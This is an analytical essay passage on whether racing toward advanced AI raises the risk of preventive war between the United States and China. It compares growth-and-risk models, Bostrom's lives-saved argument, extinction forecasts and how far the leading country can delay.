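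A second model adds a government that can give up some consumption for safety. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they spend more on safety. Risk first rises and then falls. Expecting faster growth makes people safer even before the growth arrives, because they have a better future to protect.

Rivalry could reverse that last effect. A country that expects its rival to grow much faster may attack before that growth happens, so the prospect of growth raises the risk now. The model cannot show this because it has only one decision-maker. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's earlier work, similarly objected that fear of conquest can drive a country to spend on war and dangerous technology no matter how rich it becomes.

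A third model comes closer to the problem by letting risk depend on the speed of progress itself. If doubling the speed exactly doubles this part of the yearly risk, speed makes no difference to its total, because the danger is twice as great for half as long. If doubling the speed more than doubles the yearly risk, going faster adds danger. Suppose a stretch of progress takes ten years at normal speed. The background risk is 1 per cent a year, and the risk from progress is 0.25 per cent a year at normal speed and grows with the square of the speed:

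| Speed | Years taken | Yearly risk | Total risk in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 1.25% | 12.5 |
| Twice normal | 5 | 2% | 10 |
| Four times normal | 2.5 | 5% | 12.5 |
| Eight times normal | 1.25 | 17% | 21.25 |

Doubling the speed reduces the total risk, doubling it again cancels that reduction, and going faster still raises the risk well above where it started. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept, in a passage from their newer version quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that the safest speed in such cases may be finite, though it is never zero while any background risk remains. They write in their abstract that the safest rate of growth "may easily be high".

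The risk of preventive war might not follow such a smooth curve. In Fearon's model, a state has a motive to attack only if power shifts faster than a certain threshold. Above that threshold, a faster shift may add little to the motive, and it leaves the rival less time to act. The most dangerous pace might then be a moderate one, fast enough to frighten a rival but slow enough to give it years to prepare an attack. Nobody knows where the threshold is, so a government can't be sure of staying below it.

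The economists' main result also assumes that everything affecting safety speeds up together. They show that the result can fail if technology makes the world more dangerous while safety measures improve only with time. Speeding up the technology alone can then turn a decent chance of long-run survival into certain disaster. An AI race partly fits this case. AI may speed up research on submarine detection, but trust between governments and the habit of talking in a crisis probably grow at their usual pace.

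Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that slowing technology lowers total risk only if there is a severe and lasting policy failure. A war that both sides would rather avoid but cannot prevent by bargaining would be such a failure. Their models are therefore a good argument against general stagnation, but they do not settle whether two nuclear powers should race.

In some models of the race, risk depends on competition. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that it depends on market structure, resources and institutions as well as technology. But they study the risk from AGI itself, not the risk of war.

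### Counting lives or counting extinction

The danger of war weakens Bostrom's case for speed less, because that case rests mostly on deaths from ageing and disease. On Bostrom's simplest figures, a successful superintelligence would cut the average person's yearly risk of death from about 2.5 per cent to 0.07 per cent, so reaching it five years sooner would lower each person's risk of death by about 12 percentage points.

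Suppose a race adds 4 percentage points to the chance of a nuclear war that would kill a third of humanity. That adds only about 1.3 points to the average person's risk of dying. Bostrom leaves out this added risk, because his background death rate does not depend on the race. The omission hardly matters on this measure, provided that superintelligence stops ageing soon after it arrives.

Bostrom does not claim that this settles the matter. He originally planned to study the timing that would minimise existential risk as well, but left that to future work that "might never get done". In a later comment, he declined to argue that counting only the interests of existing people is the correct approach.

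People who care mainly about humanity's survival need different numbers, because most nuclear wars would not end the species. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, experts put the chance of extinction from nuclear weapons by 2100 at 0.55 per cent, and superforecasters put it at 0.074 per cent. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimate in *The Precipice* (2020) is about 0.1 per cent over a century, which also counts a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.

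If AI halved those risks, arriving five years sooner would lower the chance of extinction by about 1 in 6,000 on the experts' estimate and about 1 in 40,000 on the superforecasters' or Ord's. The danger from a race shrinks too, because most of the wars it might cause would also leave survivors. The break-even proportions therefore stay the same, but the gain is so small that any other danger of haste with even a 1-in-5,000 chance of ending humanity would outweigh it. Someone worried only about extinction would need to base the case for speed on something other than nuclear war, such as engineered pandemics.

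### One country's speed and the world's arrival date

The examples so far compare two dates at which the world gets advanced AI, but a government controls only its own programme. Suppose the United States is due to develop advanced AI in 2031 and China in 2032. If China speeds up by six months, the world still gets advanced AI in 2031, so China's effort does not shorten the exposure, though it may frighten the United States. It would shorten the exposure only if China overtook the United States or the United States sped up in response.

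The leader can bring the date forward but has limited power to delay it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan therefore treats about a year as the longest the leader can delay without losing its lead.

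If the United States alone slowed down by five years, China would still reach advanced AI in 2032 or somewhat later. Racing would therefore bring advanced AI forward by perhaps one year, a gain worth 0.5 points when r is 1 per cent and about 0.13 points on the median expert's figure. Even a small increase in danger from racing would cancel that gain. But slowing down alone might not reduce the danger either, because China would close the gap and the fear of falling behind would shift to American leaders.

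The United States and China would therefore have to agree to take the nine-year path in the example. An agreement that held for nine years would probably also keep tension low, perhaps nearer 0.1 points a year than 0.3, and the slow path would then be safer. If each country suspected the other of cheating, tension might instead reach 0.5 points a year, and the fast path would be much safer.
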